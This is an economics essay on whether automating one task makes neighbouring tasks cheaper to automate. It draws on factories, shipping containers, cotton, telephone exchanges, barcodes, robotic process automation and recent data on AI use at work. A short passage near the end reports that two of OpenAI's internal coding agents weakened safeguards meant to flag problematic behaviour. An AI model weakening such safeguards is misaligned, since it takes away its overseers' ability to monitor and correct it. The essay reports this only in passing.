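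GAO reports that the foreign ports it selected generally use more automation than US ports, partly because they handle more containers. As with the factory machines, whether automation pays can depend on volume, even when the standard container has lowered its cost equally everywhere. US port operators also told GAO that they consider labour agreements when deciding whether to automate, and these have little to do with how easy a container is to move.

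Port automation has had disappointing results. Some port operators and other interested parties told GAO that it made work safer and more efficient, but others reported mixed effects, and at one port the automated equipment was slower than the conventional kind. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found little evidence worldwide that large-scale terminal automation had earned back its cost. Terminal operators interviewed for the report shared these doubts, which matters because a labour research centre might be expected to be sceptical.

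People in the industry expect more from automating the flow of information, according to S&P Global's account of the GAO review. Eight of the ten largest US ports have systems that share data among terminals, lorry companies and others, and these have cut lorry waiting times. The shipping container standardised the cargo's shape, but each company still kept its own records of where the cargo was and when it would move.

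### Cotton and the need for pickers

Tractors suited to row crops went on sale in 1924, so cotton farmers in the American South could have mechanised ploughing and planting long before anyone sold a reliable picking machine, but most of them continued to use mules and hand labour.

The economic historian Warren Whatley traced this to labour contracts in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (1987). Picking needed far more people than ploughing, so landowners secured enough pickers by hiring tenant families for the whole year. Suppose a farm needs four workers in spring and ten at harvest. A tractor saves four people's spring wages if the farm hires by the day, but almost nothing if it has already hired ten people for the year.

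A picking machine removes the reason for keeping the ten, so the tractor becomes worth buying too, even though its price hasn't fallen. Mechanising the harvest raises the gain from mechanising the earlier tasks. This is complementarity rather than a spillover, much as in Imas's argument about replacing a whole job.

In 1944 a Mississippi plantation grew a cotton crop entirely by machine, from planting to baling. Machines picked only a small share of US cotton in 1950, about half around 1960 and nearly all by 1970.

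Hornbeck and Naidu's *When the Levee Breaks* (2014) supports the emphasis on labour. The Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black farm workers out of the flooded counties, and most did not return. Over the following decades, landowners there mechanised more than landowners in similar nearby counties. Both groups could buy the same machines, so the difference probably came from the loss of cheap labour.

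Mechanical picking also made one neighbouring task harder. The machines gathered more leaves and dirt than people did, so cotton gins, which separate fibre from seed, needed better cleaning equipment. Coal mining was similar. According to a post on the anthropology blog CASTAC, larger mines needed more people to haul coal and prop up roofs, and blasting required more holes, which miners bored by hand.

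### Direction, size and delay

The container is the only case here in which mechanising one task clearly standardised the work and so helped to automate the next. In the factories, much of the division of labour came before the machines, and on cotton farms the last task held back the mechanisation of earlier ones. A forecast that assumes automation always spreads from easy tasks to nearby ones would have been wrong about cotton for about twenty years.

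None of the cases gives a figure for the size of a spillover, but two suggest limits. In the factory data, owners who already had an engine left about half of their tasks without power. Containers made port automation technically much easier but have not made it reliably profitable.

Nearly four decades passed between the first factory motors and the productivity gains of the 1920s, and also between the first container voyage and the Rotterdam terminal. AI should spread faster because software needs no new buildings. But in the earlier five-task example, a two-year delay was enough to cancel the spillover, so AI would have to spread many times faster than motors did for the spillover to matter there.

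The record probably makes spillovers look more common than they were, because historians mostly study machines that succeeded. Inventors patented cotton pickers from 1850 onwards, but almost nobody studies the farms that tried the early ones. The 1899 study has a similar bias, since its agents sought out the best factories. Output per hour in those factories was almost six times as high as in the workshops. Atack and colleagues estimate that output per hour across US manufacturing grew by about 1.5% a year, which would make it only about four and a half times as high after a century.

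A fairer sample would include every factory that mechanised a particular task in a given year, whether or not it later mechanised others. If most did not, the famous sequences of automation would be exceptions, even if each one fits the theory.

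## Evidence from telephone exchanges, banks and shops

Records are easier to standardise than cotton or timber, and a second machine can use the same record at almost no extra cost. If automation spillovers are large anywhere, they should be large in information work. But in telephone exchanges, the best-documented case, standardisation at first made automation harder because the telephone company had designed its standards for human operators.

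### Why telephone operators lasted so long

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had tested automatic switches since the early 1900s. The task, call switching, was also narrow. An operator connected two telephone lines by plugging wires into a switchboard. In a large exchange, one operator answered the caller and usually passed the call to a second, who completed the connection.

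AT&T had good reasons to automate. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As cities grew, AT&T needed more and more operators, and they had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names. In 1920, operators made up 65% of telephone workers with a known occupation. According to a 1930 company memo, at the current rate of growth AT&T would soon need most of the young women it was willing to hire.

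The automatic switches that AT&T tried in the early 1900s saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. By 1917 they had improved enough that AT&T recommended them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's total by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

### What AT&T had to change

Better switches were only part of the solution, because much of AT&T's other work assumed that an operator would answer every call:

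| Activity | With operators | With dial telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering | Callers gave an exchange name and four digits | Callers dialled a three-character code for the exchange, using letters on the dial |
| Billing | The operator timed the call and wrote a ticket | Exchanges needed new ways to monitor calls |
| Long-distance calls | Operators built the connection by hand | Operators still did this, but needed equipment that linked manual and automatic exchanges |
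| Equipment | Telephones had no dial | AT&T replaced telephones, rewired exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings |
| Help and emergencies | The operator was already on the line | Exchanges had to provide separate services |
| Accounts | Wages rose with the number of calls | Machines were a fixed cost, and regulators had to approve new prices |

Customers also had to learn to dial, and some refused. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, an earlier draft by Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), reports that the US Senate passed a resolution in 1930 demanding its old telephones back. The banker J. P. Morgan wouldn't use a dial either, so the New York Telephone Company laid a special line to his office.

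A fixed format doesn't always help a machine. At one time, all telephone numbers in a large city had the same form, and every directory printed them that way. But the numbers included the name of an exchange, which callers couldn't dial until AT&T put letters on the dial. The format worked well for people who spoke to operators, and changing it added to the cost of replacing the operators.

Once callers dialled numbers themselves, the exchange received each number as a series of electrical pulses. This plausibly made it cheaper to automate billing and long-distance calls, since other machines could use the same pulses. Feigenbaum and Gross don't measure those costs, so we can't tell from their study how large this effect was.

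They describe a similar overhaul at the US tax agency in the 1960s. Before it could benefit from processing returns by computer, the agency had to introduce a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from local branches to central offices. A common identifier is useful for many later tasks, such as matching a return to a payment.

### Why automating only one task can raise costs

Feigenbaum and Gross build a model around a task that is part of every activity in a firm, as switching was at AT&T. Each activity combines this shared task with one task of its own. The firm saves money if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automated:

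Cost of an activity = 1 − ½α × (number of its two tasks automated) − β if both use the same method

α is the saving from automating both tasks, before counting the benefit of a common method, and β is that benefit. The whole firm's unit cost also rises with the number of activities, but the basic trade-off is visible in a single one. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15:

| Switching | Billing | Cost |
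|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | 0.85 |
| Automated | Manual | 0.90 |
| Manual | Automated | 0.90 |
| Automated | Automated | 0.65 |

Automating either task alone raises the cost by 0.05, even if the machine is free. Once switching is automated, automating billing lowers the cost by 0.25. So the firm should automate both tasks or neither, depending on the price of the machines. In general, automating only the shared task can't save money if β is greater than ½α.

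Each machine's price is constant in the model, so the effect is complementarity rather than a spillover. The history probably involved both. Running a manual billing system alongside an automatic exchange was a continuing nuisance, as in the model, but later machines could also reuse the investment in the new numbering system.

### What happened when a city switched to dial

Feigenbaum and Gross searched historical newspapers for reports of cities switching to dial telephones. They reviewed more than 26,000 pages and, with help from AT&T's records, found 688 cities that had switched by April 1940. They then matched the dates to census records of telephone workers from 1910 to 1940 to see how the switch changed the rest of the work.

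Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched before the 1940 census. Most cities of this size changed over all at once. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in employment in cities that switched with the change over the same years in cities that had not. It also allows for different trends in each state and in larger and smaller cities. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the estimates are:

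| Telephone workers | Change after the switch to dial |
|---|---|
| Operators (women) | −36% |
| Clerks (women) | +11% |
| Electricians (men) | −10% |
| Electrical engineers (men) | +14% |
| Mechanics (men) | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

The percentage increases mostly start from small numbers, so the added jobs replaced only a few of the lost operator jobs. But the increases suggest that clerks and mechanics took over some of the operators' remaining tasks, along with new ones that the machines created. The operators who stayed handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and their average age was about a year and a half higher than before.

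So in the first two decades, automating switching seems to have moved some adjacent tasks from one group of people to another. There may still have been a spillover, since those tasks could have become cheaper to automate without yet being cheap enough to be worth automating. Employment figures alone can't show whether this happened, but they do show that a firm can automate its central task and still need people for much of the work around it.

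### Did automation at AT&T have increasing returns?

The organisational obstacles help to explain why AT&T waited until 1919, but they explain less of the following six decades, because by then the company had a standard procedure for converting an exchange. It planned for two or three years, distributed telephones and directories, taught customers to dial, hired temporary operators and finally switched the wires over, often within minutes. AT&T also learned something from each conversion that it could use in the next. This made the same task cheaper to automate elsewhere, so the spillover was between places rather than between different tasks.

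City size mattered far more by this stage. Among the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. If the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, an exchange with 50,000 subscribers saves about 10,000 times as much from automation as one with 500. In 1940, more than two fifths of Americans lived in rural areas, where the savings were smallest. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated.

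US regulation is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, because the change also took decades in Britain and Australia, where state postal organisations ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

The "increasing returns" in the title of the 2022 draft refer to a feedback loop between automation and exchange size. Large exchanges had the most to gain from automatic switches, and the switches removed a bottleneck that had limited their growth. The draft tests whether automation led to growth, using AT&T's yearly counts of telephones in mid-sized cities from 1915 to 1940. The number of residential telephones followed no unusual trend before a city automated, but grew quickly afterwards. Over ten years, the estimated gain was more than 50% of the number of telephones in an average city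 in 1919. The number of business telephones was already growing faster before automation, so its later growth is weaker evidence.

AT&T's share of US telephones also rose, from 63% in 1917 to 79% in 1932, though it was buying competitors and controlled the long-distance network. Smaller companies had installed automatic switches years earlier without threatening AT&T's position.

This loop could speed up automation without any spillover between tasks, as growing sales could in the factories of the 1890s. The evidence for the loop is also fairly thin. The 2023 revision leaves out the result on telephone growth and has a new title that refers only to obstacles. Feigenbaum and Gross kept that title for the article they published in 2024.

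### One bank, two departments

At AT&T, so much changed at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one record. A simpler case is a large US bank that began making digital images of deposited cheques in the 1990s. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied how this changed the work in two of its departments. The Boston Fed's account of the case (2002) calls the bank Cabot Bank and reports that customers deposited 2.8 million cheques there every day.

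The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Clerks there had typed in the amount of every cheque, but software could now read many of the amounts from images. Managers divided the remaining work into narrow jobs. The upstairs department dealt with exceptions, such as cheques that would overdraw an account or that a customer had asked the bank to stop. Autor and colleagues describe how managers there combined several linked tasks into more complex jobs.

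Both departments belonged to the same bank and adopted the same technology in the same period. If they had belonged to different banks, local wages or the type of customer might have explained why they divided work differently. Digital images can't be the whole explanation, since they led to narrower jobs in one department and broader jobs in the other. The American Prospect (2003) reports that the researchers saw this as an example of managers' discretion over job design.

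However, the two departments did different work, which may have constrained the managers' choices. Ordinary deposits are much alike, and a clerk can type an amount without knowing anything else about the customer. Exceptions are often connected. Someone who stops a cheque may also have an overdraft, and one person with access to the whole account can deal with both. Two departments are too few to separate the effects of the managers' preferences from those of the work itself.

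The upstairs result also shows something that the definition of a spillover leaves out. A digital image is useful to software, but it is just as useful to a clerk, who no longer has to search for the paper cheque. Suppose a clerk costs 40 cents a minute and takes ten minutes to resolve an exception, six of which go on finding the cheque. These figures, like the software costs below, are invented:

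| Cost per exception | With paper cheques | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| Software | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra cost of software | $1.00 | $1.40 |

The images cut the cost of automating the task by $2, which is a clear spillover. But they cut the cost of using a clerk by $2.40, so the bank has less reason to automate than before. A standard record speeds up automation only if it lowers the machine's cost more than the person's. It probably does when the person mainly copies or looks up data, but it may not when the person decides what to do about an unusual case.

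The bank's choices also depended on law. Autor and colleagues stress that regulation can strongly affect the short-term results of new technology. In the 1990s, a US bank could generally insist on receiving the original paper cheque before it paid, so banks that used images of cheques for internal work still had to sort and transport the paper. Congress removed much of this obstacle with a law that took effect in 2004.

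### Barcodes, from the till to the stockroom

Retail barcodes are the closest parallel to the shipping container. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) describes how grocery companies began planning a common product code in 1969. In the original US design, five digits identified the manufacturer and five more identified the product. Every firm between the factory and the shop was meant to use the code, and the bars let a machine read it. Shoppers and cashiers had no use for the bars themselves, so this standardisation would not have happened without automation.

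At first, shops got most of the benefit from barcodes, while manufacturers bore much of the cost because they had to redesign their labels. Manufacturers took part partly because they feared that each large grocery chain would otherwise demand its own symbol. By the middle of 1975, half of the items in a typical supermarket, by volume, carried a barcode, but only 30 stores were scanning them. A scanning system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars, and by 1984 only about 8% of US grocery stores had one.

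The usual account is that scanning at the till led to automatic stock records, then to automatic reordering and direct computer links with suppliers. This sequence makes technical sense because a scanner records which product was sold, not just the price a cashier would have typed in. If a shop receives 100 tins of soup and scans 60 at the till, its computer can work out that 40 remain and order more when the figure falls to 20. The supplier's computer can accept the order because both firms use the same product number.

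The evidence for each step varies a lot:

| Step | What the barcode adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning at the till | The computer can look up the price | Measured effect on productivity |
| Stock records | A count of each product sold | Dates from company reports |
| Automatic reordering | A running estimate of what is left | Plausible sequence, with no measured saving |
| Links with suppliers | One product number for both firms | Measured pattern of adoption, but not of costs |

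Basker's *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (2012) matched records of scanner installations to census data on individual grocery stores. Early scanners raised a store's output per worker by about 4.5% on average in the first few years. The gain was larger in stores that sold more packaged goods, which were more likely to carry barcodes. But the average gain was small compared with the price of the equipment, which helps to explain why stores were slow to adopt scanners at first.

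Evidence on the second step comes mainly from retailers. Kmart reported that in 1981 its staff began scanning goods on the sales floor and in the stockroom to track what needed replacing. Walmart mentioned investments in scanning at the till in every annual report from 1982 to 1986. Kmart started in the stockroom, so scanning at the till was not always the first step. The reports also don't include an estimate of how much more a stock system would have cost without barcodes. In a summary of their research, Basker and Simcoe note that most accounts credit scanning and automated stock control with transforming retail, but that there was little or no large-sample evidence for this.

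Their own data are most useful for the last step. They followed about 779,300 US manufacturers from 1975 to 1992 and recorded when each registered for a product code. A manufacturer was more likely to register if firms in other industries that sold through the same kinds of shops had already done so. For instance, a fruit canner was more likely to register if makers of salad dressing and magazines had. When these firms' registrations rose by one standard deviation, the average chance of registering in a given year roughly doubled, from 0.34% to 0.67%. With controls for the manufacturer's own industry, the chance rose by about 70%.

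Basker and Simcoe argue that registrations by some suppliers encouraged shops to buy scanners, which then made barcodes more valuable to other suppliers. Manufacturers did not respond to registrations by unrelated firms nearby, which counts against simple imitation. But the researchers could not observe most of the scanners, so they inferred the scanners' role. In their account, scanners also mainly made barcodes more useful rather than cheaper, since a canner paid the same registration fee whether or not local shops had scanners.

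Manufacturers also grew after they registered. Compared with similar firms that never registered, their employment rose by about 10% in the first year and another 10% over the next two. This could easily reflect orders they had already won from a large retailer, or sales they took from competitors without barcodes. Kmart required clothing suppliers to barcode every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987, so those suppliers had to register to make the sale.

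Barcodes almost certainly made stock control and ordering cheaper to automate, since without them someone would have had to identify each item by hand, but nobody has measured the saving. Staff still have to check the shelves from time to time, because stolen goods never pass a scanner. If shoplifters take three tins of soup from a shelf of 40, the computer still shows 40.

### Software that copies clicks and keystrokes

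AT&T and the grocery industry changed their records to suit machines. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software meant to avoid the need for such changes. It operates other programs through their ordinary screens, clicking, copying and typing as an employee would. An office can use it to move data between two old systems without rebuilding either one.

RPA is therefore a useful test of where spillovers come from. It should stay confined to a few tasks if they come mainly from redesigned records, but spread widely if they come mainly from shared installation costs.

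Automation did spread from task to task in one well-known case. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016) describes a British mobile phone company that began with two simple, high-volume tasks, one of which was moving customers' numbers to new SIM cards. By April 2015 it had automated 15 processes, ranging from credit checks to updating customer records, and more than 160 software robots were handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. This range of processes fits an explanation based on shared installation costs better than one based on a common document format. However, a company that agrees to be a case study is more likely to be a success.

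This approach has limits. Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018), in *Robotic Process Automation*, explain that it suits work that is repetitive but not frequent enough to justify a purpose-built system. People still handle rare and unusual cases. They add that a robot should cope, as a person would, when a form's layout changes but its content doesn't. Traditional RPA often fails at this because it follows fixed instructions about where to click. AI agents that can interpret a screen should handle such changes better.

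So RPA avoids redesign only where people have already standardised the work. A robot can copy a customer's address between two systems because both have a field for it, but a handwritten letter has no such field. RPA may also make later changes more expensive. A company with 160 robots that depend on its old screens has to test or rebuild the robots when it replaces the underlying system, so the spillover to that project could be negative.

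### Why so few occupations have disappeared

These spillovers have rarely automated a whole occupation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed in some form. Others had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service (boarding-house keepers) or because a different technology had made it obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen attributed only the disappearance of lift operators largely to automation.

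This is good evidence that automating part of a job does not usually lead to automating all of it within a few decades. Computers spread through offices during those 60 years, and many occupations lost important tasks to machines. If automating each task had made the next much cheaper to automate, and nothing else had prevented full automation, more occupations should have disappeared.

But we can learn very little from the count about spillovers within workflows, because an occupation survives as long as some people still do it. Telephone operators are the clearest example. AT&T had automated all its local switching by 1978, and Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the change eliminated most operators' jobs. Yet the occupation is counted as surviving because it remained on the census list.

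Workflows and occupations also cover different sets of tasks. If software took over a bookkeeping clerk's invoice entry, matching, coding and payment one after another, a whole workflow would run without people. The clerk would still have about two dozen other tasks, so Bessen's count would not change. A lift operator had far fewer tasks, so machines could take over the entire job without spreading to many tasks.

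New tasks can also hide a spillover. An occupation may gain new tasks as machines take over its old ones, as telephone clerks seem to have done after the switch to dial. The census records only the name of the job, so it doesn't show which of the original tasks machines now do.

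## What the use of AI at work shows so far

AI companies record which tasks people hand over to machines, which the census does not. But none of the main data on current AI use show directly whether firms that automate one task automate its neighbours sooner. Anthropic's Economic Index reports use anonymised transcripts, which don't show what else a firm has automated, and OpenAI's figures cover research at one company. The closest test is still by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI tasks tend to be next to each other, but their data come from a single period.

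The newer data are more informative about the integration cost, which is what a firm still has to pay for once AI can do a task. They also give some idea of whether the same spending would cover part of the next task.

### Why people delegate more in some settings

Anthropic counts a use of Claude as automated if the user hands over the task and adds little more than requests for changes. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of business use through its API was automated, compared with about half of use on the Claude.ai website. The API lets a firm's own software send work to Claude, so often nobody is present to discuss it. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding tasks were still moving from the website to automated API workflows. According to PPC Land, its sample was a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026.

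In this trend, Claude does alone the same tasks that people used to do with it. This is not evidence that automation is spreading to nearby tasks, although a firm that has connected its software to Claude for one task could use the connection for others.

The newest report in the series, from June 2026, compares Claude Code, a coding agent that works directly on a user's files, with ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office work. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more for the same kind of output. When people wanted a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

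Better models explain only part of the difference. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's stronger Opus models far more often, but among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet model, the difference was still 0.26 points. This is plausibly because an agent with access to the user's files needs less explanation. If so, giving it access for one task would make the next easier to delegate. But different people choose the two products, and programmers may be more used to handing work over. Cowork can open files too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of access.

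### Missing context

Anthropic concluded in the September 2025 report that complex uses depend on giving Claude the right information, and that firms with scattered information may first have to make expensive changes to their data and organisation.

Tests of AI's abilities usually leave out the cost of collecting the context a task requires. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* describes a study by MIT FutureTech, a research group, in which workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's answers to over 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. The answers were at least minimally sufficient, without any editing, for roughly 50% to 75% of the tasks. However, the researchers supplied all the information each task required. In a real workplace, some of it may be missing, hard to bring together or subject to legal restrictions. The study therefore measures what AI can do once the context has been collected.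 A firm that has paid to collect it for one task may be able to reuse much of it for another.

Users also name context as a limit. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 people and linked their answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned work that needs judgement, awareness of context or reasoning about a particular situation. Estimates of how much of their work AI could do were about 10 percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years' experience than among people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers know things about their jobs that AI can't easily pick up, though they may also do harder tasks. The sample is far from typical of US workers, since about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees.

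The clearest sign that automation leads a firm to record more of its work comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents there taking part in chats and scheduling meetings. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the study calls private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace".

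This is close to the recording mechanism in the definition of a spillover. If staff move a discussion about suppliers into a logged channel to help one agent, any other agent with access can use it too, including for tasks nobody has yet thought of automating. The study doesn't estimate how much this saves, and few firms would push their staff as far as an AI company does.

In other firms, employees may have good reasons to hide their automation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, one executive found that staff wouldn't admit how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the firm's output and only 7% directly benefited employees. A clerk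 who hides a working system for invoices can reuse it for the next task, but the colleague who handles payments can't, so the system only helps automate the clerk's own job.

The interviewees also said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, which suggests integration costs are still substantial. Identifying a spillover would also require knowing whether a firm's second reorganisation was cheaper than its first.

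### Strong and weak tasks in the same workflow

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose that in March they gave agents equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and the agents succeeded at 40% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 23% overall. If the researchers then stopped giving them hard tasks, the overall rate would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents. The overall rate could also understate improvement, since researchers who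 trust their agents more may give them harder work.

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing model-serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

This unevenness limits the savings from chaining. The table applies Demirer and colleagues' formula to two neighbouring tasks, assuming that each check takes one unit of a person's time and that failures are independent:

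| Success rates of the two tasks | Time with separate checks | Time with one check at the end | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% and 79% | 2.53 | 1.60 | 37% |
| 79% and 25% | 5.27 | 5.06 | 4% |

If a person could do the weaker task by hand in three units, the second pair would take only 4.27 units, so the firm would leave that task to a person, breaking the chain. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's figures are averages over many separate assignments rather than measurements of linked tasks.

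Fixed formats and better records are also unlikely to help much with a task that AI often gets wrong for other reasons. An agent that logs every fault in a training run creates useful examples for somebody who wants to automate fault diagnosis, but the log does little to help an agent that can't yet write good serving code. Saving $5,000 on installation might persuade a team to hand over a task that AI gets wrong one time in five, but probably not one it gets wrong three times in four. Spillovers should therefore matter most for tasks that AI can almost do well enough, and the set of such tasks changes quickly as AI improves.

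Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to internal company figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "led" work when it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's models also improved during those months, which could explain the rise without any spillover from one automated task to another.

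### Shared connections and written procedures

A firm can lower the integration cost of later tasks by building connections that any AI system can use. The best-known standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and other large AI companies later adopted. Someone sets up a small program, called a server, for each system the AI needs to use, such as an accounts database. The server gives the AI a list of actions, such as finding an invoice by its number, and the inputs each action needs. Any AI application that follows the protocol can then use the same server.

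An office with three AI applications and eight other systems might need 24 separate connections if there is no common standard. With a common standard, it needs 11 pieces of software that follow the protocol: the three applications and one server for each of the eight systems.

The saving on a second task depends on how many systems it shares with the first. Suppose invoice matching uses the accounts, email and purchasing systems, and payment approval uses the accounts, purchasing and banking systems. If each connection costs $5,000 to set up and secure, connecting payment approval costs $15,000 on its own but $5,000 after the office has automated matching, a spillover of $10,000.

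A shared standard can also remove this spillover. If the accounting software company supplies a ready-made server to all its customers, the office gets the connection cheaply whether or not it has automated anything. As with the government rule on electronic invoices, automation becomes cheaper, but not because of the office's earlier automation. There could still be a spillover between firms if the software company built the server because other customers had already automated their work.

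Firms can reuse written procedures in a similar way. Anthropic's Skills, for example, are folders of plain instructions, sometimes with short programs, that an agent opens when a task needs them. A firm could put the rule about one supplier's delivery charge in such a folder, where every agent in the office could find it.

But procedures go out of date. Huxiu reports that one firm's chief investment officer found AI had based its financial forecasts on old assumptions. If several agents follow the same outdated file, they all make the same mistake, so a payment agent won't catch the matching agent's error. Firms also have to maintain what they build. In the same interviews, the operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out the cost.

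People also apply what they learn on one task to the next. In the March 2026 report's data, users with at least six months' experience of Claude were about 10% more successful than newer users, and PPC Land notes that a gap remained after controlling for the type of task, the model and the country. If the gap reflects learning, training staff for one task lowers the cost of automating others. It could also reflect selection, because people who got poor early results are more likely to have stopped using Claude.

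To measure how much firms save, researchers could compare the hours that similar firms spend setting up the same second task, with and without connections left over from the first. This would be better than counting the firms that use MCP or written procedures, since an office may install a connection and use it for only one task. The yes-or-no question in the US adoption survey doesn't measure setup hours.

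### Does general AI make standardisation unnecessary?

The main objection to expecting large spillovers from AI is that general systems can work with existing documents and software as they are. An agent that can read a scanned invoice, follow an untidy email and click through an ordinary website can do what robotic process automation was meant to do, without the fixed formats that older software needed. If automating the first task doesn't require tidying up the work, it won't leave behind tidier work that makes the second task cheaper to automate.

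AI companies already pay for some of the adaptation that each firm used to pay for itself. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes companies that build copies of popular websites on which AI agents can practise. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse to train later models. Three hundred copies would cost $6 million, or 60 cents per user if spread over ten million users. An ordinary office could then have an agent use one of the original websites without paying anyone to build a connection to it.

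Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic's office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company* describes a workplace where work no longer has to go through a fixed system. That seems too strong, since Anthropic discourages unlogged conversations. Agents still need a record, even if its format may not matter much.

An invented breakdown of the cost of automating invoice matching shows what the objection gets right:

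| Cost | Older software, starting from scratch | Older software, after invoice entry | General AI, starting from scratch | General AI, after invoice entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitising and formatting | $60,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Access and permissions | $15,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Writing down rules | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Testing and setting up checks | $20,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
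| Total | $110,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $26,000 |

General AI cuts the spillover from $80,000 to $24,000, even though it makes matching cheaper to automate in both cases. Access and testing account for $15,000 of the remaining $24,000, and the office could share them among many tasks. So if the objection is right about formats, AI's spillovers should spread more widely through a firm and be less concentrated among tasks that use the same documents.

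Their size then depends on whether permission and checking stay expensive. The evidence on permission is mixed. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use. This is an AI chain in ordinary work, with one human decision at the end, and the access Claude needs to find the fault also lets it make the repair.

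A company that lets an AI agent read invoices may not let it pay them. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57% of the organisations it surveyed used agents for workflows with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that cross teams or run from end to end. This may be partly because each additional team has its own systems and its own reasons to refuse access. The survey comes from a company that sells agents, and it doesn't show whether success in one team made the next team easier to persuade.

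A failure in one task can also make others harder to automate. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. It also reports that the company tightened monitoring and restricted internet access after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Controls like these can apply to agents that did nothing wrong, including those working on other tasks.

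The effort of checking looks more persistent. Anthropic's January 2026 report covered use in November 2025, and Anthropic economist Peter McCrory told Axios that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human oversight more valuable there (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). Models have improved a lot since then, but people remain closely involved in well-paid work. In the chat and Cowork data from Anthropic's June 2026 report, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third.

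Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at Anthropic, agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Suppose a one-hour session has 12 minutes of agent work and four waits of 12 minutes each. Doubling the agent's speed saves six minutes, but removing one wait saves 12. So a firm in this position gains more from letting one check cover two tasks than from a faster model.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, and anyone running six at once should expect most to be waiting. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce, which is stronger evidence that attention is scarce than idle agents are.

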